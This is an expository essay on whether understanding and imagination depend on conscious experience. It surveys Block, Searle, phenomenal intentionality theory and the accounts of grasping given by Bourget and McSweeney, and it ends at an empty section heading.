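# Does understanding depend on conscious experience? Qualia as a source of meaning and imagination

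## What is claimed about experience, meaning and rules

Some philosophers, and a few physicists and biologists, think that understanding depends on conscious experience. In their view, felt experience gives thoughts and words their meaning and lets minds invent rules that no existing rule would have produced. If they are right, a system does not understand anything just by following formal rules. Their opponents attribute meaning mostly to the causal links between a mind and its surroundings or to the part a mental state plays in reasoning. Several of the technical terms in this dispute have a different meaning in everyday use.

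### Experience and aboutness

*Qualia* (singular *quale*) are the felt qualities of experience, such as how sandpaper feels under the fingers, how a skunk smells or how bright purple looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, some writers also assume that qualia are non-physical, that they cannot be put into words, and that nobody can be mistaken about their own. A philosopher who denies that qualia exist may be rejecting only these further assumptions. The claims about meaning and imagination need only the plain sense of the word. *Phenomenal consciousness* is having experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be in that state. A sleeper has it during a nightmare but not during dreamless sleep.

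Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, separated phenomenal consciousness from *access consciousness*, which is the availability of information to a system for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not the system feels anything. In one of his examples, you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's account, you experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. His example of access without experience is imaginary but builds on real cases. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can guess correctly about shapes in a region where they report seeing nothing. Block imagined a patient who learns to prompt his own guesses, so that the knowledge that there is a horizontal line comes to him without any visual experience of it. Apparently no such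 patient exists, but the case is conceivable, which is enough to show that the two concepts differ.

A thought that snow is white is about snow. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*, which has nothing special to do with intending to act, and they call what the thought represents its *content*. Perceptions also have content. A glance at a desk may represent that there is a blue cup on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), the dominant view until fairly recently was that states with content and states with a feel form two separate and independent groups. On that view, a belief about taxes belongs to one group and an itch to the other, so we shouldn't expect the itch to help explain the belief. People who tie meaning to experience reject this division.

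### Rules that anyone can follow

A *formal system* is a set of symbols with rules that apply to their shapes alone, whatever the symbols mean. Sudoku is an example. Its nine digits could be replaced with nine colours without changing the solution to any puzzle, because no rule treats the digits as numbers. An *algorithm* is a finite list of steps that a person or machine can carry out without insight, such as the school method for adding long numbers in columns. Anything an algorithm can do is *computable*. *Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for arranging them, while *semantics* concerns what they mean. A proofreader who knows no Finnish can spot an unclosed bracket in a Finnish contract without understanding what the contract requires.

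A very small system is enough to show how far syntax can go by itself. It has two symbols, K and M. Write down any row of them and apply these rules, in any order, for as long as possible:

1. Where an M stands next to another letter, erase the M.
2. Where two Ks stand side by side, replace the pair with a single M.
3. When only one letter remains, stop.

Suppose the row is M K K M K. Erasing the first M leaves K K M K. Replacing the pair of Ks with M gives M M K, and erasing the two Ms leaves K. Every step shortens the row by one letter, so a row of *n* letters always takes *n* − 1 steps. The order of the steps does not affect the final letter.

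K can stand for an odd number and M for an even one. The row then becomes a sum, and the final letter shows whether the total is odd or even. For instance, 4 + 7 + 3 + 10 + 5 is 29, which is odd, and the procedure ended in K. The rules work under this reading because adding an even number never changes whether a total is odd or even, and two odd numbers add up to an even one. But K could equally stand for pressing a light switch and M for leaving it alone. The final K then means that the lamp has changed from on to off or from off to on. Someone who follows the rules without knowing either reading will still get every answer right under both.

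In 1948 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, described a "paper machine", a program in plain English that a person carries out by hand, in this case to play chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the operator need not know the rules of chess, or even that the strings of letters and numbers coming out are moves in a game. John Searle's later Chinese Room, an argument that manipulating symbols cannot produce understanding, puts a person in the same position with Chinese characters.

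### What counts as understanding, and as imagining

Denying that the operator of such a system understands is easier than saying what the operator lacks, because "understanding" covers several different achievements.

Bourget's *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* distinguishes believing a fact from *grasping* it. In one example, Tara, a twelve-year-old who is good at mathematics, reads in a reliable book that the sun's volume is 1.3 million times the earth's. She knows what the sentence says, believes it and can reason with it, but she first takes in how big the sun is when she sees a scale drawing of the two bodies. Similarly, most adults know that life is short but seldom grasp it. One rival account explains grasping as skill in making inferences, but Tara could already make the inferences before she saw the drawing, and it is not obvious that she makes them any better afterwards.

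Seeing why something is so is another kind of understanding. Anyone who looks at the table can know that the coffee has spilled, but understanding why it spilled requires connecting the spill with something else, such as the knee that knocked the table. Philosophers of science have mostly had this kind of understanding in mind, and many distrust the feelings that go with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) credits Henk de Regt with the argument that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists, for example, get a rich sense of understanding from very poor explanations. This is a good reason not to identify seeing why with an "aha!" feeling. It has less force against Bourget's example, because the look of the two discs on the page made the difference to Tara, not a sense of satisfaction. It also leaves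 open whether a being with no experience could know what a sentence means.

"Imagination" also has more than one sense. It can mean forming images, as when someone shuts their eyes and pictures their kitchen, or inventing possibilities, such as a tax that no country has levied or a game that nobody has played. People often do one without the other, as when they picture a friend's face or think up a tax without visualizing anything. The interesting claim about imagination concerns invention. David Chalmers (2023) observes in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that visual imagery sometimes improves human performance on mathematical tasks, but this does not show that abstract work requires imagery.

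### Three claims that can come apart

With these terms in hand, it is possible to state the view as three separate claims.

- The *meaning claim*: meaning or understanding depends on phenomenal consciousness.
- The *imagination claim*: the creation of new concepts and rules depends on phenomenal consciousness.
- The *exclusion claim*: no system understands merely by running an algorithm.

A person can consistently hold any one of these three claims and reject the other two. They often appear together, so a sympathetic reader may take them for one idea.

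Someone can accept the meaning claim and also believe that running the right program, on any hardware, is enough for experience and everything else that understanding requires. She must then reject the exclusion claim, because she thinks some systems understand merely by running an algorithm. She may also reject the imagination claim if she thinks blind trial and error can find a new rule without any experience.

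The exclusion claim also has supporters who give experience little weight. Defenders of the "robot reply", a well-known response to Searle, concede that a computer shut in a room cannot know what its symbols mean. They think a program alone is not enough because it lacks contact with the world, so they propose giving the computer cameras, microphones and arms. It could then learn about hamburgers roughly as a child does, by seeing and handling them. Their reply does not require the robot to feel anything, and it leaves open whether something without feelings could be an inventor.

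Someone who holds the imagination claim might accept that bookkeeping software understands what a debt is, simply by running as it does, and still insist that only a creature with experiences could have come up with the concept. Supporters of this claim have to be especially careful about which kind of consciousness they mean. Searle cited reports of epileptic patients who carry on walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, mechanically and supposedly without any consciousness. Because flexibility and creativity disappear along with consciousness, he inferred that one function of consciousness is to promote them. Block warned that this kind of reasoning confuses two concepts of consciousness. If these patients have lost access consciousness, that loss alone might explain their mechanical behaviour, and the cases would then provide little evidence about what felt experience contributes.

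### The argument that links them

The meaning claim and the exclusion claim are independent, but a further premise takes us from one to the other:

1. Understanding requires phenomenal consciousness.
2. Running a program does not suffice for phenomenal consciousness.
3. So running a program does not suffice for understanding.

The reasoning is valid. If running a given program is not enough for experience, a system could run it without experiencing anything. If understanding requires experience, that system would understand nothing, so running the program is not enough for understanding. The same reasoning applies to every program. Replacing "understanding" with "inventing new concepts and rules" gives a parallel argument from the imagination claim.

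Critics can therefore attack either premise. Many functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does in a system rather than by what the system is made of, will say that the right program is enough for experience. Others will deny that understanding and experience must go together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, and that a sophisticated robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding a word of any language.

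Even if both premises are true, it does not follow that a machine running a program cannot understand. The machine might have experience for some reason other than its program, perhaps because of the material of its circuits or the way its parts act on one another. Searle himself said that brains are machines and that brains think.

Chalmers goes further and argues that silicon chips can support qualia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument. If surgeons replaced the neurons in your visual cortex one at a time with chips that did the same local job, your beliefs would presumably stay the same, including your beliefs about your own experiences. It is hard to accept that you could still believe you see colours while having no visual experience at all, so it seems that your visual qualia would survive. The argument concerns chips that copy a brain cell by cell, and it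 gives no reason to think that an ordinary computer feels anything. Still, anyone who concludes that a particular machine does not understand needs the extra premise that nothing else about the machine gives it experience.

The first premise must also hold for every possible system. The best-known version of the meaning claim is phenomenal intentionality theory, the view that experience fixes what thoughts are about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, however, the theory covers only intentional states that actually exist and allows for merely possible ones that have nothing to do with consciousness. That version therefore implies nothing about a program that nobody has yet run.

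Both premises have a long history. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, and David Hume that all our simple ideas first arise from simple impressions. Chalmers cites both in support of the thesis that thinking requires the senses, which is close to the meaning claim but not identical to it. On his reading Aristotle was speaking only of humans, and in any case a being might have experiences without having senses. Chalmers describes "pure thinkers" that have never sensed or pictured anything but consciously reason about arithmetic, although they could not fully possess concepts such as *red* or *loud*. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz anticipated the premise about programs in the *Monadology*. He asked readers to imagine a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until they could walk into it as into a mill. Inside they would find only parts pushing on other parts, and nothing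 to explain a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance and not to a machine. But inside an enlarged brain they would also find nothing to explain a perception, only cells releasing chemicals that act on other cells. Anyone who thinks that brains produce experience therefore needs some reason other than the mill for denying that programs do.

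## The view that experience fixes what thoughts are about

Phenomenal intentionality theory explains what thoughts are about in terms of experience. Uriah Kriegel defines *phenomenal intentionality* as the aboutness a mental state has purely because of how it feels. He traces the term to papers by Brian Loar and by Horgan and Tienson (2002) that circulated in the late 1990s. Suppose you see a red cube. According to the theory, having an experience of exactly that kind is enough to represent a red cube. Nobody has to interpret the experience, and it would still represent a red cube if you were hallucinating.

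### How much aboutness comes from experience

Supporters disagree about how an experience is related to its content. On *identity* versions, they are the same thing. Mendelovici (2019) takes this view in *Reply to Philip Woodward’s Review of The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, holding that experiences give rise to intentional states by being identical to them. On *grounding* versions, such as Katalin Farkas's, a state has its content in virtue of the experience, much as a banknote has its value in virtue of what people will exchange for it. Because nothing can ground itself, the experience must be distinct from the content and more basic. Grounding versions therefore explain all aboutness in terms of something that is not yet about anything. Identity versions need not do this. Their supporters can explain the content of unconscious states in terms of the content of conscious ones and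 leave open why conscious states have content.

They also disagree about how much aboutness experience accounts for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three strengths:

- *Weak*: some intentional states consist in experience.
- *Moderate*: every intentional state either consists in experience or gets its content at least partly from states that do.
- *Strong*: every intentional state consists in experience.

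The weak version falls well short of the meaning claim, because it allows most aboutness to have nothing to do with experience. Charles Siewert and Chalmers have defended it, and many philosophers who explain experience by representation, rather than the reverse, accept it. Only a few, including David Pitt, Farkas and Mendelovici, hold the strong version. Most supporters, among them Loar, Horgan and Tienson, Kriegel, Adam Pautz and Bourget, hold at least the moderate version, which Siewert has also defended. Loar and Pautz think that only perception and other sensory states get content directly from experience. Pitt extends this to abstract thought, a view that requires thinking to have a feel of its own.

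### What your duplicate would believe

Horgan and Tienson begin with ordinary perception. When you see a red pen on a table, you experience the red as belonging to the pen, and the pen as lying somewhere in a room. People who feel pain in an amputated foot still feel it in a particular place. The feel of these experiences already presents things as being a certain way.

They then define *phenomenal duplicates* as two creatures whose total experience is exactly alike for as long as they exist. Nothing else about them has to match, so your duplicate might have a body like yours or no body at all. If you see a picture hanging crooked, your duplicate has the same experience, which is accurate only if there is a picture in front of it and the picture is crooked. Your duplicate might be wrong when you are right, but the same condition determines whether each experience is accurate. Your duplicate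 would also check in the same way. It might seem to itself to hold a level against the frame, and then seem to discover that the wall was uneven or that the picture was a hologram.

Horgan and Tienson next argue that your duplicate has beliefs. It accepts that there is a crooked picture, and its acceptance feels just like yours and leads to the same apparent actions. They think a state with all these features is a belief. The duplicate will also wonder whether to cook meatloaf, think that there is beer in the fridge, and believe that a picture behind it is crooked. With so many concepts, it can form scientific hypotheses about things too small to see. Horgan and Tienson conclude that experience alone gives you and your duplicate a lot of shared content.

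Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, tested the link between thought and feeling on himself. He thought that George Bush was President of the United States, and television images of a speech came to mind. After a short break he had a thought with the same content and noticed nothing Bush-like. If the same thought can come with different feels, or with none, its feel doesn't seem to determine its content. Supporters of the view can reply that several feels may fix the same content, just as 9 + 3 and 7 + 5 have the same total. This reply explains how the feel could vary, but not how it could be missing. However, Wilson admitted that he might have misjudged his own experience. He also described "momentary zombies", who are like us except for brief gaps in which their thoughts continue without any experience. A moderate theorist can allow for such gaps if the thoughts in them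 get their content from experiences at other times.

Critics have also challenged the step from perception to belief. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that the conclusion requires experience and content to vary together in a way that nobody has established. They doubt that experience fixes any content beyond perception. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) adds that Horgan and Tienson do not make clear which kind of content they mean. These criticisms are strongest against the later steps, because it is easier to accept that your duplicate sees a crooked picture than that it shares your views about electrons. Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that experience is enough for some content. The meaning claim also requires that there be no content without experience.

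### Being right or wrong without an interpreter

Siewert argues from a single experience. Suppose things seem to you exactly as they do when something X-shaped appears to be on your left. Then it looks to you as if something X-shaped is there, and the way things look is accurate if it is there and inaccurate if it isn't. So having the experience is enough to make you right or wrong, and any feature that does this is intentional.

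A cross on a map is different, because it could stand for a church or for buried treasure until someone decides which. A critic might suspect that experiences also need an interpretation, which we supply without ever noticing. Siewert argues at length against the possible sources of such an interpretation.

Gertler (2001), in *The relationship between phenomenality and intentionality*, raised a different objection. Even if certain feels guarantee certain contents, this might be because the contents bring the feels with them. Any triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles, but this alone does not show which feature explains the other. Siewert replied in *Phenomenality and intentionality* that he had claimed that experience is itself intentional, not that it is more basic than content, and that he had separate arguments against some attempts to explain experience by content.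 This reply meets Gertler's objection by making the conclusion more modest. The modest conclusion supports the weak version but gives no reason to think that experience is the source of content everywhere else.

### A brain in a vat

Loar also appeals to an old thought experiment, as do Horgan and Tienson. In it, you are lying on a beach with an iced coffee while an exact copy of your brain floats in a vat, where a computer feeds it the same signals your own brain receives. It seems natural to say that the copy also believes it is on a beach, and that it is wrong. This is awkward for anyone who thinks all content comes from causal contact with things, because the copy may never have had any contact with sand or coffee.

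The example shows at most that some content depends only on what is inside the head. The two brains share their internal organisation as well as their experiences, so the shared content might come from the organisation instead. Loar tries to rule this out by arguing that causal relations among brain states cannot account for the shared content, even combined with the descriptions a thinker uses to pick things out. He thinks experience can account for it, because an experience seems to be of something whether or not anything is there.

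Wilson objects that what philosophers can imagine in these cases depends on the theories they already hold. Some think that seeing consists in actively exploring the world with a body, and they find it no easier to conceive of a brain in a vat seeing a lemon than of a box of air seeing one. Loar anticipated a similar objection and replied that theory affects how we interpret experience but does not create it. Wilson, however, thinks the dispute is about whether the brain has any experience to interpret.

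Horgan and Tienson have an argument that relies less on imagination. The outside world affects your experience only by stimulating your sense organs, which affect it only by sending impulses to the brain. The same impulses should therefore produce the same experience, whatever causes them. This is persuasive if experience is an effect of those impulses, but Wilson's opponents of the vat think it is an activity involving the world. If so, the same impulses might not be enough for the same experience, just as a tennis player practising against a machine may make exactly the strokes she would make in a match without playing one.

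### Searle's connection principle

Searle tried to show that content requires experience. He started from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way, which he called the *aspectual shape* of the thought. Lois Lane can admire Superman without admiring Clark Kent, although they are the same man. In simplified form, the argument runs:

1. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape.
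2. Unconscious facts about neurons, behaviour and outside causes cannot fix an aspectual shape. Only consciousness can.
3. So an unconscious state has an aspectual shape only if it is a disposition to have conscious states.
4. So every intentional state is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

Searle called this link between unconscious content and consciousness the *connection principle*. On his view, while Lois is busy with her tax return, her admiration for Superman consists in her brain's readiness to produce conscious thoughts about him as Superman. Other supporters of phenomenal intentionality make the related argument that only experience could determine which of several similar things a person means.

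Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument for the principle is that he cannot think of anything else that would distinguish genuine aboutness from the imitation kind. They also argue that no reading of "potentially conscious" makes the principle both plausible and a threat to cognitive science, which uses unconscious representations to explain much of what we do. If a state is potentially conscious whenever some change to the brain would make it conscious, the rules by which you parse a sentence might qualify, and the principle would exclude very little. If the state must be able to become conscious in the brain as it is now, a memory that a head injury has made inaccessible would lose its content, which is hard to believe.

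A defender can reply that the memory is still the kind of state that produces conscious thoughts when nothing interferes, whereas parsing rules never do. But the defender still has to explain why only states of that kind can have content. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubted that many cognitive scientists care whether parsing rules count as mental. They can use the rules to predict which sentences people will misread either way.

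According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Van Gulick argued that Searle's notion of aspectual shape already assumes consciousness, and that on a more neutral notion, other things might explain aspectual shape. For instance, a company might keep two files on one customer, one under her maiden name and one under her married name. If a clerk corrects the address in one file, the other stays unchanged. The files represent the same woman in two ways, though neither file has experiences. Searle could answer that the files are about her only because people use them that way. This is a fair point about files, but nobody reads brain states, so it does not show that the content of unconscious brain states also depends on someone using them.

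### States without any obvious feel

*Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the theory a nonstarter because so much intentionality is unconscious. It recommends first explaining unconscious representations by their content and functions, and adding consciousness only when needed. Supporters can respond to an apparent counterexample by denying that the state has content, arguing that it involves experience, or deriving its content from experience elsewhere.

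All three responses can be applied to the example of reaching for a mug. As your hand moves, a visual process you are unaware of adjusts the gap between your finger and thumb, and a cognitive scientist might say that this process represents the mug's width.

Searle and Mendelovici would deny that the unconscious process represents the mug's width. Mendelovici thinks science loses little by this denial. Everyone agrees that such processes respond to things in the environment and do useful work, and that it can be fruitful to treat them *as if* they represented something. Bourget and Pitt suggest that some unconscious states might be experiences we are unaware of. The process could then get its content from experience in the usual way, but it is hard to say what evidence would reveal an experience that its owner can't notice. Kriegel instead treats the content as derived. On his account, the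 process represents the mug's width if an ideal interpreter, perfectly rational and fully informed about the underlying facts, would be disposed to say that it does. The content then comes from this imagined interpreter's experience rather than from yours.

Beliefs raise a similar problem because people keep them while asleep or thinking about something else. You still believe that monkeys like bananas during a dreamless sleep, and apparently nobody claims that this belief is an experience. Galen Strawson and Pitt say that the belief has no content and that only the conscious thoughts you are disposed to have about monkeys do. Searle and Bourget say that the belief inherits its content from those thoughts. The disagreement may be partly about words, since both sides describe the sleeper in much the same way.

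Christopher Peacocke raises a more serious objection to the inheritance view. A manager might tell himself that he is not sexist, and have conscious thoughts that support this, but treat women worse than men. We would naturally say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs. If he does, what people believe depends partly on what they do and not only on the thoughts they are disposed to have.

Some thoughts also seem to depend on the environment. Alice lives on Earth and Twin Alice lives on a distant copy of it, and their experiences have always been exactly alike. Each has a brother called Bob, and each thinks, "Bob is happy." If Alice's brother is happy and Twin Alice's is secretly miserable, Alice's thought is true and Twin Alice's is false. Since their experiences are the same, experience alone cannot determine which Bob each thought is about.

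Siewert, Kriegel and Farkas deny that the two thoughts differ in content. On a simple version of their view, both sisters think that the person called "Bob" in their surroundings is happy. The surroundings determine who that is, just as they determine which day "today" picks out. Loar, Bourget, and Horgan and Tienson give each thought two contents. One comes from experience and is the same for both sisters, and the other involves a particular Bob. On Horgan and Tienson's account, the shared content leads to the particular one because each sister assumes that there is a person of a certain sort. Her thought is then about whoever fits closely enough and stands in the right relations to her. Few supporters say that the sisters' experiences themselves are about different Bobs, because that would mean giving up the idea that experience depends only on what is inside the head.

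The two-content account is attractive because it explains both what the sisters' thoughts share and how they differ. But a being with the same experiences and no surroundings would have only the shared content, and its thoughts would refer to nobody. Wilson asks what this content is, if we can't describe it by mentioning the things that ordinary thoughts are about.

### Is the content of experience itself meaning?

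In *Qualia and the Formal Structure of Meaning*, Arsiwalla (2024) proposes that the content of experience *is* meaning, whereas phenomenal intentionality theorists use experience to explain meaning. Arsiwalla uses "meaning" for what something signifies to a person immediately, before any deliberation. Arsiwalla's examples include sudden insights, love, being moved by music and near-death experiences.

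Arsiwalla borrows a distinction from the logician Gottlob Frege to extend the idea to raw feels such as pain. The *reference* of an expression is the thing it picks out, and its *sense* is the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. Arsiwalla treats mental representations as the mind's counterpart of symbolic expressions. On this view, when you see Venus, you are aware of the sense of your representation and not of the planet itself.

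The formal part of the proposal describes two routes from things in the world to meanings in the mind:

- *Reference*: physical objects → relations among physical objects → relations among mental models.
- *Sense*: physical objects → mental models of them → relations among mental models.

For Venus, the reference route goes through facts such as the planet's position between Mercury and Earth. The sense route goes through whatever model the person has formed, perhaps of a light seen at dawn. If the two routes always ended in exactly the same place, sense could never differ from reference, so Arsiwalla requires only a looser match between their endpoints. Mental models can also act on one another, as when a person's model of herself affects how she models the world.

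The scheme places meaning in a network of relations, but it doesn't explain why any of those relations should be felt. One of Arsiwalla's examples of a semantic space is a word embedding, a computer model that places words close together if they tend to occur in similar contexts. Such a model can have the right kind of structure whether or not it has any experience. The link to experience therefore rests mainly on the examples in which "meaning" is close to personal importance. A piece of music can matter a great deal to someone without expressing anything that could be true or false. Frege also held that different people can grasp the same sense, which makes Fregean sense an odd model for something private.

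### Why programs are not yet excluded

The moderate version, even if true, does not rule out a system that understands merely by running an algorithm. Even if supporters extended it from actual minds to all possible minds, they would still need to know which systems have experiences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that consciousness might reduce to the role a state plays in reasoning or to the way it tracks the surroundings. All content would then come from experience, as the theory requires, and a machine with the right organisation might have both experience and content. Horgan and Tienson are pessimistic about such reductions. They find it deeply puzzling that a physical state feels the way it does. Because they think feeling and content come together, they find it equally puzzling that the state is about what it is about. But this puzzle, like Leibniz's mill, applies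 to brains as much as to machines.

The moderate version also allows borrowed content, since Kriegel's account, as stated, does not require a state with derived content to belong to a conscious being. His ideal interpreter might ascribe thoughts about pawns to a chess program as readily as it ascribes a representation of a mug's width to the process guiding your hand. Excluding the program therefore requires the stronger claim that understanding depends on experience in the system itself, not just experience somewhere.

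## The view that understanding is itself an experience

Tara believed that the sun was 1.3 million times the size of the earth, but she grasped this only when she saw a drawing, and Bourget thinks experience made the difference. His claim allows a thought to get its content from other speakers or from causal contact with things. The thinker could still fail to grasp that content because she lacked the right experience. The experience must also be her own. On Kriegel's account, a chess program might get content from an ideal interpreter, but on Bourget's, the program still would not grasp anything.

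### A belief about tomatoes

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, describes a complete achromat, a person who sees no colours, who believes that ripe tomatoes are red. Her belief is genuine, and when she asks a shop assistant for a red shirt, her words express a desire for a red shirt. She may even reason about colours better than the assistant. But Bourget thinks she does not grasp what she believes. Knut Nordby, an achromat who knew the physics and physiology of colour thoroughly, wrote that none of this knowledge could help him understand "the true nature of colours". He could not compare his own state with the one he lacked, so his testimony is better evidence that he lacked something than of what he lacked.

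Frank Jackson's Mary is a similar case, invented for a different purpose. She is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. Jackson argued in 1982 that she learns something when she leaves and sees red, so the physical facts cannot be all the facts. Bourget changes the story so that Mary cannot even imagine colours while she is in the room. His Mary already knows that ripe tomatoes are red, and she comes to grasp this when she sees one. Many physicalists give Jackson a similar answer, that Mary meets an old fact in a new way. Dualists can accept Bourget's description too, so his use of the case does not depend on whether Jackson's argument succeeds.

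Taking in a colour unsurprisingly requires experience, but Bourget also has examples without a special sensory quality. Jane has smoked for over fifteen years and knows the risks, but stops only when a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer. One more case should hardly change her estimate of the danger, so Bourget says that she has come to grasp what she already believed. A sceptic will say that she was simply frightened. Bourget accepts that emotion can change behaviour without improving grasp, but replies that Jane's grasp is meant to have improved. He can stipulate this about his own example, but we would need other evidence to tell whether a real smoker's grasp had improved.

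Large numbers provide a less emotional example. We easily see that 7 × 100 = 700, but most people who know binary notation still have to work out the same equation when it is written as 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100. Bourget argues that if we grasped the numbers themselves, the equation would be equally obvious in both forms. He concludes that we mostly grasp the numerals and the rules for handling them. If so, a person doing long multiplication is somewhat like the operator of Turing's paper machine, because both mostly follow rules for handling symbols.

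### The case against inferential skill

Most rival accounts explain grasping by what a thinker can do. Stephen Grimm holds that someone who grasps a structure can anticipate how some parts would behave if others were different. Daniel Wilkenfeld requires a mental representation that the thinker can manipulate in useful ways, and Jonathan Kvanvig requires an ability to answer a range of questions. Bourget classes these as versions of an *inferential theory*, on which a person grasps a proposition to the extent that her thought of it has the right inferential connections to her other mental states. These include practical connections, such as the step from "smoking is bad for me" to an intention to stop.

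One of his four objections is that nobody has said how to measure the connections. If a thinker can draw *k* of the first *n* consequences of a proposition, her grasp of it might be *k*/*n*. But every proposition has infinitely many consequences and a finite brain can draw only finitely many, so as *n* grows, *k*/*n* shrinks towards zero and nobody grasps anything. If we ask instead what she could infer with unlimited memory and perfect logic, she grasps everything she can think. This refutes a simple measure but does less damage to the general idea. There are infinitely many French sentences too, and we can still say that one student speaks better French than another without calculating a fraction.

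Bourget also argues that inferential skill is not enough for understanding. Someone who knows that the sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres can infer that it is larger than a house, that it would make a bad tennis ball, and so on indefinitely, without taking in how big it is. Similarly, the achromat might connect her thoughts about red with more of her other thoughts than a person with colour vision does, yet understand red less well.

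He also says the skill isn't necessary. You can grasp the shape of the page or screen in front of you perfectly well without ever noticing that two identical triangles would make it up. Bourget adapts another example from the philosophers of science Peter Lipton and Michael Strevens. After playing with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, someone may understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards but be unable to explain it in words. This example is weaker, because the same person could probably turn the handle and predict when a planet would next seem to reverse, which is just the kind of ability Grimm has in mind.

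The last objection is that the inferential theory makes some good explanations circular. We want to say that Jane began to act on her belief because she grasped it. But if grasping the belief means being disposed to act and reason in line with it, we have explained her new disposition by citing the same disposition. An inferential theorist can answer that the explanation cites a broad ability to account for one use of it, as when we say that a tourist managed to order lunch because she speaks French. But something must still have given Jane the ability, and Bourget suggests what it was.

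### Thinking with experiences

Bourget originally proposed that to grasp a proposition at a given moment is to have an experience with that proposition as its content. This implies, awkwardly, that Tara never grasped the proposition, strictly speaking, because nobody's visual experience presents a ratio of exactly 1.3 million to one. In 2015 he accepted this consequence, saying that what looks like a partial grasp of one proposition is really a full grasp of a vaguer one.

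In later work Bourget allows for partial grasping. On the revised theory, a thinker grasps a proposition to the extent that experiences of its constituents, or of something close to them, make up her thought of it. A constituent is anything she would have to experience to experience the whole. For example, she could not experience a square next to a circle without experiencing circularity. Tara experiences a relation close to the right one, and the look of the two discs completes her thought, which is something like "the sun is *this* much larger than the earth". The experience has to be part of the thought and not merely occur at the same time. Someone who daydreamed about a red car while thinking about tomatoes only in words would not be helped to grasp that tomatoes are red.

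People also still grasp things they are not thinking about. Mary grasps what red is even when she is asleep, because her thoughts about it depend on experiences she can call up from memory. Bourget therefore counts being disposed to have the relevant experiences as grasping, as well as actually having them.

Bourget's most abstract case involves Sue, a philosophy student. She learns that one kind of fact *supervenes* on another if the first never differs between two possible worlds unless the second does too. Her teacher asks whether the existence of a god who exists necessarily would supervene on the number of stars. Sue is baffled, but years later she sees that the answer is yes, because the god would exist in every possible world, so its existence would never differ between them. She has no experience of gods, and she doesn't need any experience of stars to understand this. According to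 Bourget, she consciously works through sentences, in inner speech or on paper, and experiences the logical structure of the claim.

One objection is that this reasoning may depend only on language processing, which merely happens to be conscious. Bourget replies that consciousness is the medium in which people do this reasoning, and that we need a reason to suspect it plays no role. He concedes that the same processing could in principle occur unconsciously. His reply therefore supports a claim about how people reason, but leaves open whether another system could do the same reasoning without experience.

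He acknowledges that we can experience very little in the relevant sense. In his view, experiences can present something as a person, as dangerous or as a cause, but not as an electron or a contract. He suggests that their range is roughly limited to the things our prehistoric ancestors often needed to think about. Bourget (2021), in *Grasping*, calls consciousness the "CPU of the mind", where we do our most important thinking, and reconciles this with the narrow range of experience by saying that we grasp much less than we can think. This is consistent, but a physicist who designs a working particle detector would ordinarily count as understanding electrons very well. If she only partly grasps them, then much of what we value in expert understanding seems to come from something other than grasping.

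People naturally say that ChatGPT understands a question, yet most do not think its servers are conscious. Bourget's reply to this objection is similar. He uses "grasping" for whatever unites cases like Mary's and Tara's, just as "fish" is meant to pick out animals by their inner nature. People who know no marine biology may call whales fish, but whales are still not fish. On this usage, a system without experience grasps nothing. It could still have some other state that served it just as well, and deciding whether to call that state "understanding" would tell us nothing more about the system.

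### Matching the thought to the experience

An experience and a belief can fail to connect even when they concern the same thing. In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney imagines someone who has read many unillustrated books about agaves. She can say how the leaves of two species differ, but she can't picture the difference or tell which plant is which when she sees them. McSweeney also imagines a Mary who leaves her room and is so overwhelmed by the colours that she never realises they are what she used to read about. Both women have true beliefs and see the things those beliefs are about, but they don't grasp what they believe because they don't connect the two.

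McSweeney therefore adds a further mental act, which she adapts from the philosopher Edmund Husserl and calls *fulfilment*. It has three parts:

1. The thinker perceives, pictures or hallucinates something.
2. She has an "empty" thought, one that does not present its object in the way perception does.
3. She matches what she experiences with what she is thinking about.

All three normally happen together, usually without effort, as when the less flustered Mary sees a tomato and thinks "so that's a red tomato".

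Fulfilment also gives McSweeney a different explanation of why grasping comes in degrees. Each act fulfils a proposition in one way, and most propositions can be fulfilled in endlessly many ways. To fulfil the proposition that a table is made of wood, you might see the table from above or in dim light, feel its grain, or imagine it with a nick in the top. Each act adds something to your grasp, but you will rarely if ever complete it. The thought that you have the start of a migraine right now may be an exception.

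Grasping a belief better doesn't have to make it better justified. If Mary dreamed of a red tomato while still in her room, she could correctly match the dream to her belief that some tomatoes are red. She would grasp the belief better but have no more reason to hold it, because she could not tell whether the dream had got the colour right. McSweeney concludes that grasping and knowing are separate goals of inquiry. She adds that a *zombie*, an imaginary creature without any experience, could not grasp anything but could arguably know things.

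McSweeney's account improves on Bourget's first version by explaining how a person can have the right experience and still not benefit from it. But a thinker can only match a thought with an experience if the thought is already about something, so fulfilment does not explain where a thought's content comes from. McSweeney also leaves open how far her view fits with the stronger forms of phenomenal intentionality theory. Someone who explains understanding by abilities could also point out that the agave reader lacks an obvious ability, since she can't recognise an agave.

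### Whether understanding has its own feel

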